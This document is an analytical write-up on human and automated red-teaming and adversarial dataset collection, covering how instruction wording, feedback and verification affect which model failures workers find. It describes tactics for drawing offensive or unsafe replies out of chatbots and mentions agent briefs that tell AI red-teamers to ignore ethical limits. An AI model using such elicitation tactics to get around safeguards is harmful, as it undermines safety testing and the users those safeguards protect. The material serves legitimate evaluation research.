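The instruction "Make the model fail" doesn't tell workers which failures the developers want, how far they may go or when an attempt counts. A few more sentences can settle these points, but researchers have rarely tested different wordings on people. The most direct evidence comes from a chatbot project at Facebook, where researchers replaced the instructions and measured the effect.

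### Open questions instead of profanity

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to talk to a chatbot and get it to say something offensive. Each conversation had 14 messages, beginning with the worker's. The worker marked every reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people later checked the marks. The researchers collected 5,784 conversations with ten chatbots.

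Xu and colleagues wanted training data for a filter that would stop offensive replies before a user saw them. Workers often began by swearing or writing something plainly offensive. Existing filters already caught such language, so these conversations did little to improve the new one. The chatbots also tended to copy what people wrote to them, so a swear word in a reply might just repeat the worker's own.

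The new instructions suggested that workers ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity. To estimate the effect of the instructions, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same. If p is the probability of the outcome, the odds are p / (1 − p), and a factor with coefficient b multiplies them by eᵇ. The examples in the table start from roughly the average shares in the whole collection.

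| Outcome | Coefficient of the new instructions | Odds multiplied by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate raters judge the chatbot's reply unsafe | 0.19 | 1.2 | 25% becomes 29% |
| The worker in the conversation judges the reply unsafe | 0.70 | 2.0 | 25% becomes 40% |
| The worker's own message counts as unsafe | −0.36 | 0.7 | 50% becomes 41% |

Workers became less offensive and the chatbots became somewhat more offensive, though the size of the chatbots' increase depends on who was judging. The workers in the conversations had read the new instructions, which may have made them quicker to mark subtle remarks as unsafe. The separate raters had a different task, so their figure is a better guide to what the chatbots wrote, but it is less certain because it is only just statistically significant.

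Xu and colleagues don't say that they randomly assigned workers to the old or new instructions. Their analysis accounts for the choice of chatbot and each worker's experience, but anything else that changed between the two versions could have contributed to the difference.

Even so, it is surprising that the share of offensive replies rose. Across the whole collection, the chatbots replied offensively to about a third of the offensive messages and only 12.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, the fall in the share of offensive messages from 50% to 41% would have lowered the share of offensive replies from about 23% to 21%. If the instructions caused the rise, the new messages must have been better at drawing out offensive replies than earlier messages of the same kind. These failures are also more useful to a developer, because ordinary users are more likely to ask a civil question about a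 sensitive topic than to swear at a chatbot.

### Practice, and the workers who come back

Workers who have done a task many times usually do it better. They may have learned from practice, or the less successful workers may have left. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues included in their analysis both the number of tasks each worker had done so far and the total they eventually did.

Workers improved with practice, and those who kept going were also better to begin with. Based on the separate raters' judgments, the odds of an unsafe reply were about 1.5 times as high in a worker's eleventh task as in their first. Between two workers with the same experience so far, the odds were about 1.8 times as high for one who would go on to do ten more tasks than the other. Even on their first task, before any practice, the workers who later returned did better than those who didn't. Xu and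 colleagues suggest that success encouraged these people to continue, and they recommend letting workers repeat the task. The drawback is that a few productive people then write much of the data, using whatever tricks they favour.

Workers also did better as a conversation went on. Each further message multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.15, so the odds were more than five times as high for the chatbot's last reply as for its first. Xu and colleagues believe workers were discovering the particular chatbot's weaknesses, and advise making conversations long enough for this. However, workers' own messages also became more offensive as the conversation went on, and the chatbots replied more offensively to offensive messages, which may explain some of the increase.

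Practice also seems to have helped three annotators with postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe how they wrote 100 questions on Dynabench for a workshop contest, trying to fool one of the best question-answering models of the time. When one of them worked alone, the success rate rose from zero in the first session to 44%, 50% and finally 61%. In pairs, they succeeded about 60% of the time from the start. These rates exclude a few questions whose answers the annotators thought the platform had scored wrongly, and each is based on few attempts.

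The organisers offered annotators trial runs before the questions counted, and Romero Diaz and colleagues recommend them to other projects. A trial lets annotators form first guesses about what the model can't do, and may help a group agree on which questions are worth trying. The project had no comparison group without trial runs, so the recommendation is based on the team's own experience.

They also recommend keeping a list of what works. Theirs included questions that require reading the whole paragraph, questions about something that appears in it several times, and questions worded as a five-year-old might ask them. The model tended to give short answers, and the platform's scoring rule often accepted incomplete ones because enough of their words matched. The annotators therefore began asking explicitly for full answers, such as the "full location" of a television show's plot.

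Such a list makes the work faster, but it can also make the questions strange. One of the team's own questions begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass" and continues for another 17 words. The instruction to fool the model doesn't require a question that anybody would ask. Romero Diaz and colleagues suggest that platforms also score how natural a question is.

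Successful questions were slow to produce. Each took 26 minutes when one person worked alone, 23 minutes for a pair (46 minutes of combined working time), and 74 minutes of combined working time for all three. The researchers describe working in pairs as almost as efficient as working alone, but this is true only of elapsed time. They did find the paired sessions more engaging and thought they might reduce the risk of burnout.

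### How projects word the task

Some instructions describe technical categories in everyday language. The plain labels in *Adversarial NLI*, such as "definitely correct", let workers start without learning what entailment means. But workers may judge a statement by what they know about the world instead of by the text. For example, if a text says that the ferry to Skarness stops in September, a worker who knows that it now runs in winter may label "Visitors can take the ferry in January" as definitely correct, even though the statement contradicts the text.

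Other instructions hint at a method. *Beat the AI*, for example, advised workers to avoid the passage's own wording. The study can't isolate the effect of this hint, because the same workers also saw a live model answer the easy questions.

Red-teaming briefs often have to explain what counts as a bad answer too. In its 2022 brief, reprinted in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asked workers to "make the AI behave badly". It did not define harm, but it gave a few example topics, such as the assistant's views of people from different cultures, and invited workers to make up their own. It also repeated the lesson from Facebook, encouraging open questions on sensitive topics over attempts to get "obvious profanities".

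The Facebook project's brief is narrower, in the version that Feffer and colleagues reprint under the company's later name, Meta. It defines hate speech, personal attacks and profanity. Workers are asked to avoid clearly offensive wording in their own messages, which can't exceed 30 words. They judge each reply by whether it would be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online.

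Definitions like these should help workers agree on what to mark, but they also limit what workers look for. For example, dangerous medical advice given politely isn't hate speech, a personal attack or profanity, so a worker following Meta's brief has no reason to search for it. It counts as harmful under Anthropic's brief, but a worker may never think to test for it. In either case, finding no such replies in the collected data would be weak evidence that the model doesn't produce them.

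Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people and 190 automated, and found thirteen ways in which instructions differ. Five concern mainly the text itself:

- how narrowly it names the subject
- its length, from one line to more than 500 words
- whether it includes examples
- whether it defines harm
- what it allows and forbids

The other eight cover the expertise required, the system under test and how people reach it, each participant's role, how someone judges success, the report format, the limits on time and other resources, whether people work at the same time, and what they receive for the work. Time limits ranged from half an hour to two weeks, and payments from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for an expert's ten hours. Because so much varies, Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing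 the instructions. They ask projects that can't publish the exact instructions to cover at least these thirteen points when describing them.

### A simulation with 45 sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues ran a simulation in which AI agents followed the instructions, to measure how much the wording matters. They started with five real briefs written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each brief for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) and three levels of detail. The broadest level named only the kind of harm, the middle one named a subtype, and the narrowest added a specific harm.

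The same small language model wrote 100 attempts from each of the 45 sets of instructions. An automatic procedure refined the attempts, and the researchers tried each one on five target models, making 22,500 tests. Another language model scored the answers, and 20,812 of the tests produced a usable result.

| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
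| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad / intermediate / specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

It would be easy to conclude that a brief should include examples and leave out definitions. But the researchers did not add or remove either one. They compared briefs that already had them with briefs that didn't, and there were only five:

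| Original brief | Words | Examples | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan | 159 | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | 373 | Yes | Yes |

In the published averages, the group with examples (the Anthropic and UK briefs) had a success rate 6.6 percentage points higher than the group with definitions (the Meta and UK briefs). Since the UK brief is in both groups, the whole difference must come from the other two. If each brief produced about the same number of usable attempts, the versions of Anthropic's brief succeeded about 13 points more often than those of Meta's.

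One unusually effective brief from Anthropic or one unusually ineffective one from Meta could therefore explain much of both results. The two briefs differ in more than examples and definitions. For instance, Meta's limit of 30 words per message may have remained after the rewriting and made the attempts shorter. Anthropic's "examples" are also only suggested topics, so the result isn't clear evidence for giving people worked demonstrations. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the briefs may explain part of these effects.

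The result for length has the same weakness, because the original briefs ranged from 73 to 373 words and differed in many other ways. It also depends on the method of analysis, since long instructions had the highest average success rate but short ones did better once the analysis adjusted for the other factors.

The level of detail is a fairer test because the researchers set it for every brief. The best level depended on the kind of harm. From the broadest level to the narrowest, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Each kind of harm had only one case at the narrowest level, so these figures may reflect how well the target models resisted those three cases more than the effect of being specific.

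Together, the four properties of the instructions explained only about 6% of the variation in results. Adding the target model, the kind of harm and the original brief raised this to about 10%. The kind of harm mattered nearly as much as the target model. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the model.

Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when a stronger commercial model wrote the attempts and when it was the target. That makes the results more credible for AI agents, but people may respond differently. Language models readily imitate examples in their instructions. Workers can too, but they may also get bored with an example or avoid it because everybody else is using it. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions lowered success by making refusals more likely, but a paid worker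 is unlikely to refuse a task because its terms are clear. The simulation also counted successes without measuring their variety, and variety is one of the main reasons for hiring people.

### Explanations and feedback

In a randomised trial with people, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, tested two other ways of guiding workers. Nobody saw a model during the work. Workers on Mechanical Turk read a passage and wrote multiple-choice questions that should be hard but have one clear answer. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups:

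- The baseline group only wrote questions.
- The justification group also explained, in one to three sentences, the reasoning each question required and what made it difficult.
- The expert-feedback group took a tutorial and then went through three rounds of writing, after each of which researchers graded the questions, sent comments and kept the best 80% of workers.
- The crowd-feedback group followed the same steps, but after the first round other workers did the grading.

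Each group produced about 1,500 questions for the final comparison. Nangia and colleagues then had ten people answer about 480 questions from each group and compared people with two models, RoBERTa and the stronger UnifiedQA. The table covers only questions on which the annotators agreed unanimously, because a low score on an ambiguous question doesn't show a weakness in the model.

| Group | Cost per question | People's lead over RoBERTa | People's lead over UnifiedQA |
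|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1.75 | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Justifications | $2.00 | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Crowd feedback | $5.00 | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Expert feedback | $3.76 | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

Asking for justifications didn't make the questions harder. In a sample of 100 justifications, 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and most of these were empty remarks, such as saying the question needed "good and deep knowledge". The rest were generally much better, so explanations may still help when a project rewards good ones or removes workers who copy. But the trial suggests caution about requiring an explanation for every example, as the *Adversarial NLI* instructions did after each success.

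On questions where everybody agreed, expert feedback roughly doubled people's lead over both models. For UnifiedQA, however, this increase is based on few questions. The model got about 20 of 271 wrong in the expert group and about 13 of 340 in the baseline group. When questions with some disagreement were included, UnifiedQA trailed people by slightly less with expert feedback than without. The expert group also had fewer questions on which everybody agreed, so some of the added difficulty probably came from ambiguity.

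The expert-feedback method both teaches workers and selects them. Only a fifth of the workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round, so the last questions came from people who had received advice and passed several rounds of selection. The trial can't show whether the advice or the selection mattered more. In the Facebook project, where workers selected themselves by returning, both practice and selection appeared to have an effect.

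Crowd workers were more expensive and less effective as graders than experts. Their agreement with one another scored 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the crowd-feedback group, the questions became harder mainly between the first and second rounds, the only stage when experts did the grading. Expert grading took about half an hour per worker, but even with that time included, the expert method cost $4.23 per question, compared with $5.00 for crowd feedback. After training, a question in either group cost the same as in the baseline, so the average cost per question falls as a project grows.

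Feedback also encouraged workers to take a shortcut by writing generic questions, such as "Which of the following is true?" These made up about 15% of the questions in the expert group and 3% in the baseline group. They fit any passage, and their difficulty lies in the answer choices. They can therefore meet a standard for difficulty without being original, although the graders had also scored creativity.

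Two older datasets were harder for models than any of the four groups' questions. Their designers had asked for particular kinds of question, such as ones about causes or the order of events. Nangia and colleagues take this as a sign that modest restrictions on the subject of the questions can help. The older datasets also used different kinds of passage, so the restrictions may not be why they were harder.

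### Letting workers find the gaps

Researchers can't easily see what is unclear in their own instructions. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, therefore had workers search for cases that the instructions don't settle. They drew partly on *Beat the Machine*, but their workers looked for weaknesses in the instructions instead of in a classifier. The task was to label pictures according to questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and the method had three stages:

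1. Workers searched the web for pictures whose correct label was unclear, and gave each a short tag, such as "toy dog".
2. The researchers decided which label some of these pictures should get and added the decisions to the instructions.
3. Other workers labelled pictures with the new instructions.

Some submissions surprised the researchers. One worker sent a picture of a chihuahua tagged "toy dog", and they learned that the term also refers to small breeds. Another sent a photograph of a man, which looked careless until they recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

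Searching for unclear cases was hard to explain. In early trials, some workers searched the web for "ambiguous image" and submitted optical illusions and similar pictures, or found more pictures of the example case. In the final version, 9 of 15 workers submitted a suitable picture when they worked independently. When workers could see what others had already found, 14 of 15 did, and the pictures covered six kinds of ambiguity instead of four.

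Pradhan and colleagues compared five versions of the instructions on six labelling tasks. The simple averages over the six tasks are:

| Added to the basic question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 78% |
| Pictures of unclear cases, with labels | 86% |
| Tags describing unclear cases, with labels | 89% |
| Both pictures and tags | 89% |

Examples helped more when they settled a doubtful case than when the researchers picked them at random. A short description worked at least as well as a picture, perhaps because a worker can apply "statues don't count" to any statue. Workers also applied the examples to related cases. In one task, a picture of a robot dog marked "no" led them to reject stuffed toys too, raising accuracy on stuffed toys from 22% to 100%. Each figure comes from only nine workers. Many of the unclear test pictures also belonged to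 the same categories as the added examples, so the gain would probably be smaller with more varied pictures.

Asking more workers doesn't help if they all misunderstand the instructions in the same way. In one version of the task, the researchers wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs, because they imagined training a system to avoid animals. When the instructions included randomly chosen examples, the majority vote of nine workers was wrong on most of the unclear pictures.

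A similar gap in the instructions for an error-finding task produces false failures. If a classifier labels a wolf "not a dog" and the worker thinks a wolf is a dog, the disagreement counts as a model error only if the instructions are read as counting wolves as dogs. Workers trying to fool a model have a reason to look for such cases, so settling them in advance would remove an easy way to succeed without finding a useful error. Nobody has yet tested the three-stage method on this kind of task.

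### Limits on what workers have to read

People who try to get offensive replies have to read them, and so do those who check the results. In the Facebook project, at least seven people read a typical chatbot reply: the worker in the conversation, three others who checked the reply's label, and at least three more who sorted the messages by type of offence. Discouraging profanity probably made the work a little easier on the checkers, since workers wrote fewer offensive messages.

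An open brief like Anthropic's can limit the strain, because workers choose their own topics and can avoid subjects that distress them. They lose that choice when a brief names one specific harm. Letting workers skip material can also help. The linguists could skip any passage on Dynabench, although they did so to avoid unpromising texts.

Feffer and colleagues found that briefs for people often restrict what participants may do, while briefs for AI agents often include instructions to ignore ethical limits. But the rules for people may exist to protect the system rather than the participants. Under Gray Swan's brief, for example, participants may not take destructive actions and should request permission for any action likely to do more harm than good. The brief doesn't cover when participants should stop for their own sake.

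*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who prepared red-teaming prompts had to make judgment calls without clear guidance or support. A brief could spare workers some of these decisions by listing off-limits subjects and specifying when to end a conversation. The brief will help only if workers can stop without losing much money, which is difficult when most of their pay depends on confirmed failures.

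Using AI agents to write the attempts only partly reduces people's exposure to harmful material. The simulation by Feffer and colleagues had no human participants, but the researchers still read some of the results, including accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. They argue that anyone planning such a study should allow for the reviewers' exposure too. Workers in the Facebook project estimated what share of people would find each reply unsafe. A project could use such severity ratings to warn reviewers or to send the worst material only to people who have agreed to read it.

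## Checking that the error is the model's

Suppose a timetable shows that the ferry to Skarness runs from May to September, and a worker misreads it. Asked for a statement that is definitely incorrect, the worker writes "Visitors can take the ferry in August". The model correctly classifies the statement as definitely correct, and the worker sees a message saying they have fooled the model. If they had written a statement that was definitely incorrect but easy for the model to classify, they would have been asked to try again. Asking workers to fool a live model therefore selects for wrong labels as well as real model errors.

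### Why the problem grows as models improve

A simplified calculation shows how strong this selection can be. Take a task with two labels, and let e be the share of examples that writers label wrongly and m the share that the model gets wrong. Assume that the two kinds of mistake are independent. The writer and the model then disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, and the share of apparent failures that are really the writer's errors is

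e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)m).

If writers mislabel 5% of their examples, those mislabeled examples account for 17% of the apparent failures of a model that gets 20% wrong. The share rises to half for a model that gets 5% wrong, and to 72% for one that gets 2% wrong. It rises because a better model makes fewer real errors while the writers' error rate stays the same.

These figures are illustrative. The model's error rate on the examples workers write, m, should be higher than its error rate on a standard test because the workers are trying to fool it. Examples that are hard for a model are often hard to label too, so e probably rises as workers try harder. The formula leaves out cases where the writer and the model make the same mistake. The system records those as correct answers, so a project that checks only apparent failures never finds them.

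*Adversarial NLI* shows the same pattern. The first three rows of the table give percentages of all statements collected, and the last two are calculated from the published rates.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent failures | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Validated failures | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Unconfirmed failures | 11.35% | 8.52% | 8.87% |
| Unconfirmed share of apparent failures | 38% | 51% | 51% |

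With the stronger model in the second round, validated failures fell by more than half, but unconfirmed ones fell by only a quarter. Since unconfirmed failures fell too, this isn't evidence that the writers became more careless. Not all the unconfirmed failures were the writers' mistakes, because some statements were probably ambiguous and the verifiers must sometimes have been wrong.

### What verifiers confirm

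Nie and colleagues sent each apparent failure to two verifiers. If both agreed with the writer's label, the example counted as a validated failure. If they disagreed, a third verifier broke the tie. Verifiers could also overrule the writer's label.

One example that needed a tie-breaker used a text that describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The writer labelled the statement "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as "definitely incorrect", but the model chose "definitely correct". One verifier agreed with the writer and another chose "neither". The third agreed with the writer, so the example stayed. A model that chooses "neither" will be marked wrong, although one of the three verifiers also chose it.

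How much such a rule helps depends on how many of the apparent failures are real. The next table continues the earlier illustration, in which writers mislabel 5% of their examples. It assumes that each verifier independently confirms 90% of the real failures and mistakenly confirms 20% of the writers' errors.

| Model's error rate | Writers' errors among apparent failures | After one verifier | After two of three agree |
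|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 18% | 10% |
| 2% | 72% | 36% | 22% |

With the best of these models, more than a fifth of the "validated" failures are still the writers' errors, about ten times the share with the weakest. If a project keeps the same checking rule while the target model improves, its data will therefore get worse. Adding verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes, and unclear instructions may lead them to make the same ones.

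For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues used a weaker test. Three people tried to answer each question in the validation and test sets, and the question counted as answerable if at least one gave the writer's answer. About 88% of the questions written against BiDAF passed, as did 85% for BERT and 83% for RoBERTa. The researchers removed the rest. They didn't apply the test to the 10,000 training questions in each collection.

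A question with two right answers can easily pass a check that requires only one of three people to agree with the writer. In the text about the mill at Harnby, the fire and the reopening both happened on a 5 May. If a worker asks "What happened on 5 May?" and highlights the fire, a model that answers with the reopening appears to be wrong. If each of the three people is equally likely to choose either event, the chance that at least one chooses the fire is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. Requiring at least two of them to agree with the writer would lower the question's chance of passing to 50%.

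The answerability test also doesn't check the model's answer. The word-overlap rule counts the long but correct answer about Ada Collis and her ninety pounds as a failure. It would stay recorded as a failure after the test, because all three people would answer "Ada Collis" and the question would pass. To catch this mistake, someone has to compare the model's answer with the passage.

### How much verifiers agree

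In *Models in the Loop*, three workers from a separate, trained group judged whether each question was valid. Bartolo and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a score that corrects for agreement by chance. The formula is

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C),

where P is the share of pairs of verdicts that agree and C is the share that would agree by chance. The study's kappa was 0.46.

The meaning of a kappa of 0.46 depends on how often people reject a question. Suppose 10% of all verdicts were "invalid". Two verdicts would then agree by chance 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and a kappa of 0.46 would mean that they actually agreed about 90% of the time. Most of this agreement would be about questions that both people accept. When one person rejected a question, a second would reject it only 51% of the time, and this figure is more important because the purpose of checking is to find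 the bad questions.

The researchers used manual checks as well as the three verdicts. They think stricter validation is one reason workers fooled their model less often than in an earlier study. When workers had no assistant, the validated model error rate was 1.86%, compared with 8.8% in the earlier study, which used a weaker model, RoBERTa. The comparison can't separate the effects of the better model and the stricter checks, so validated error rates from projects with different checking rules aren't a reliable measure of progress.

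To save money, a project can check only a sample of what workers write. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised study in which some workers tried to fool a model and others wrote questions without one. Other workers checked about 20% of the more than 150,000 questions collected, and the researchers checked a small fraction themselves. They discarded all of a worker's questions if at least 20% of those checked were faulty.

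This removes the worst workers but leaves the other workers' mistakes. Suppose a worker writes 100 questions, gives a wrong answer for 15 of them, and passes because the sample has the same error rate. If the model answers all 15 correctly and gets 17 of the 85 sound questions wrong, it appears to fail 32 times. Nearly half of those apparent failures are the worker's mistakes, although only 15% of the questions are faulty. This matters because some of the study's training sets consisted entirely of questions that had appeared to fool the model.

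Kaushik and colleagues paid 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each one the model got wrong, so a worker could double the pay. As they describe the rule, the bonus depended on the model's answer, not on a verifier's verdict, so a worker's honest mistake could earn as much as a real model failure. *Adversarial NLI* and *Models in the Loop* avoided this by paying bonuses only for confirmed failures.

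### Screening workers and discarding their work

Careful projects also try to screen out unreliable workers from the start. *Beat the AI* admitted workers from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States who had completed at least 1,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk, with more than 98% of them approved. Bartolo and colleagues also tried requiring Amazon's "Master" qualification, but this requirement made no substantial difference to quality and slowed collection by nearly 90%.

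In training, workers who met the requirements wrote questions for two given answers, highlighted the answers to two given questions, wrote one complete question-answer pair, and then did a full task against BiDAF, the weakest of the three models. The researchers read the results and decided who could continue. Unlike a record of approved work on other tasks, a test like this shows whether a person understands the task.

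After each batch, the researchers reviewed a sample of every worker's tasks. For a worker who had completed n tasks, the number reviewed was

⌊5 log₁₀ n + 1⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. That gives 6 tasks out of 10, 11 out of 100 and 16 out of 1,000. The rule keeps the workload manageable, but the most productive workers, who have the most influence on the dataset, get the least scrutiny per task. If fewer than 80% of a worker's reviewed tasks were satisfactory, the worker was out and the researchers discarded all of that worker's data.

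Eleven tasks are too few to judge a worker reliably. A worker needs at least nine satisfactory tasks out of the eleven to reach 80%. Someone who does 70% of tasks properly has about a 31% chance of passing a single review, while someone who does 90% properly has about a 9% chance of failing and losing everything. Repeated reviews catch more of the weaker workers, but they also fail more of the good ones by chance.

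Discarding everything also throws away good work. A worker at 75% is below the threshold, but three-quarters of that worker's tasks are satisfactory. The rule makes sense if the researchers can't check every question, or if they suspect cheating. If the worker has only misunderstood one instruction, it would often be easier to correct the misunderstanding and recheck the affected questions.

Verifiers may also reject good questions that are too hard for them to answer, and a project that wants to find a model's weaknesses then loses some of its most useful examples. In *Beat the AI*, the share of questions that failed the answerability test rose from 12% with BiDAF to 17% with RoBERTa. Question writers may have made more mistakes when they faced the stronger model, or they may have written harder questions. A randomly chosen validator's average F1 score on the test questions fell from 78.5%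 to 73.7%, which is some evidence for harder questions, but wrong answers from the question writers would lower that score too.

Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that their test inevitably removes some valid questions. They used it mainly to make the three collections comparable. However, removing every question that all three people missed also affects comparisons between people and models, because it makes people look better than they would on the full set of valid questions.

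### When experts write the questions

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI tried to avoid these problems by recruiting specialists. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the process. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly researchers, professors and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

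Before submitting a question, a contributor had to test it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced a question that passed this test and went to human reviewers.

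A question with a wrong official answer is likely to pass such a test, even if the contributor believes the answer is right. A model that solves the problem correctly will be marked wrong, and models will rarely happen to give the contributor's wrong answer. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong official answer and nearly all of these passed. They would then make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions sent for review. The 3% is invented, and some attempts were probably versions of the same question, but the calculation shows how much the test can raise a low error rate.

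The review was not a reliable way to remove these questions. Each question had one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees in the field, and organisers and expert reviewers then chose the best questions. But the reviewers mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines. According to the original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, they did not have to fully verify a contributor's solution if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes may not be enough to find a mistake in a problem meant to challenge a specialist.

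Before release, the organisers ran two audits of 200 questions each. Students from leading American universities solved the questions in full, and the organisers discussed each suspected error with the auditors and the question's author until they agreed. The first audit found common problems, such as open-ended questions and answers that depended on rounding. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the collection before the second audit. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

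The exam first appeared with 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI, and now has 2,500. After its release, the organisers offered the public rewards for finding errors. They also removed questions whose answers a model could easily find on the web. Questions from a spare pool replaced some of those removed, according to Scale Labs.

### How many of the answers were wrong

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), independent experts worked with Crow, an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the other 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to *Nearly 29 percent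 of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, a report by the news site The Decoder.

The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found about 18% disagreement. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* attributes much of the difference to the rules for counting. The organisers' figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to mark a question as faulty. The organisers prefer a process with several reviewers and a reply from the question's author, because in several cases one reviewer knew something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer.

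The organisers also argue that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience and may not be in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option. Both arguments are reasonable. But if outside experts can't confirm an answer because it isn't in the literature, users of the exam can't tell whether a model that disagrees with it is wrong. The organisers also have an interest in a low figure. Even so, the lower estimate of 18% is too high to ignore in a test made of questions that models appeared to fail.

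The most extensive check so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team examined the question, the official answer and the explanation separately for all 2,500 items. They accepted 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and put 689 in a separate set because they could not establish whether those were valid. Some of the revised items had mistakes only in the explanation, which don't affect a model's score, so fewer than 1,143 of them had wrong answers.

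For each revision, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and another group chose one or combined them. The revised question had to test the same thing as the original. One chemistry question, for example, was impossible to solve because its molecular masses were wrong, so the team replaced them. In all five subjects that the team revised, the official answers were much more often wrong than vague or badly formatted.

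The team then tested several models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the text-only questions. The right half of the table covers only the questions that the team had changed or given a different answer.

| Accuracy | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
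| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

For most models, the gain on all questions was about 26% of the gain on the changed ones. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, roughly a quarter of the text-only questions must have had their wording or answer changed. This is well above the organisers' figure of 15.4%, though some changes only fixed formatting or wording.

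After correction, all the models in the table scored higher on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. The way questions were selected would explain this, since a question was included only if the original models failed to give its official answer. A question with a correct official answer had to be hard for those models, but an easy question could be included if its official answer was wrong. Once the answers were corrected, some of these questions turned out to be easy for newer models.

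The repairs may also have moved some answers closer to the ones models give. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. One question was what share of the drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than 100%, because the two jobs use slightly different calculations on the graphics chip and can produce slightly different probabilities. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. But the original answer could be correct for a real system, and the question's author may have meant to test that practical knowledge. If so, the correction replaced a valid hard question with an easy one.

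For cases like this, keeping the 689 uncertain items separate is better than deleting them or forcing a decision. Each item has a note on why it is uncertain and what kind of expert could settle it. Developers can leave these items out when they compare models, and specialists can still return questions to the main test.

Wrong official answers matter more as models' scores rise. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score only about 85%. That hardly mattered in early 2025, when leading models scored below 10%. The organisers have since announced a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, and in September 2026 released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%. At that level, even a moderate number of wrong official answers would account for many of the model's apparent errors.

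### Using models to check the answers

Both outside audits used AI to find suspicious answers, but people took part in the decisions. Zhai and colleagues had several leading models attempt each question eight times and compared their answers with the official one. Strong disagreement was a reason for experts to look more closely. Because people were involved, the totals from these audits can't show how accurate the AI would have been alone.

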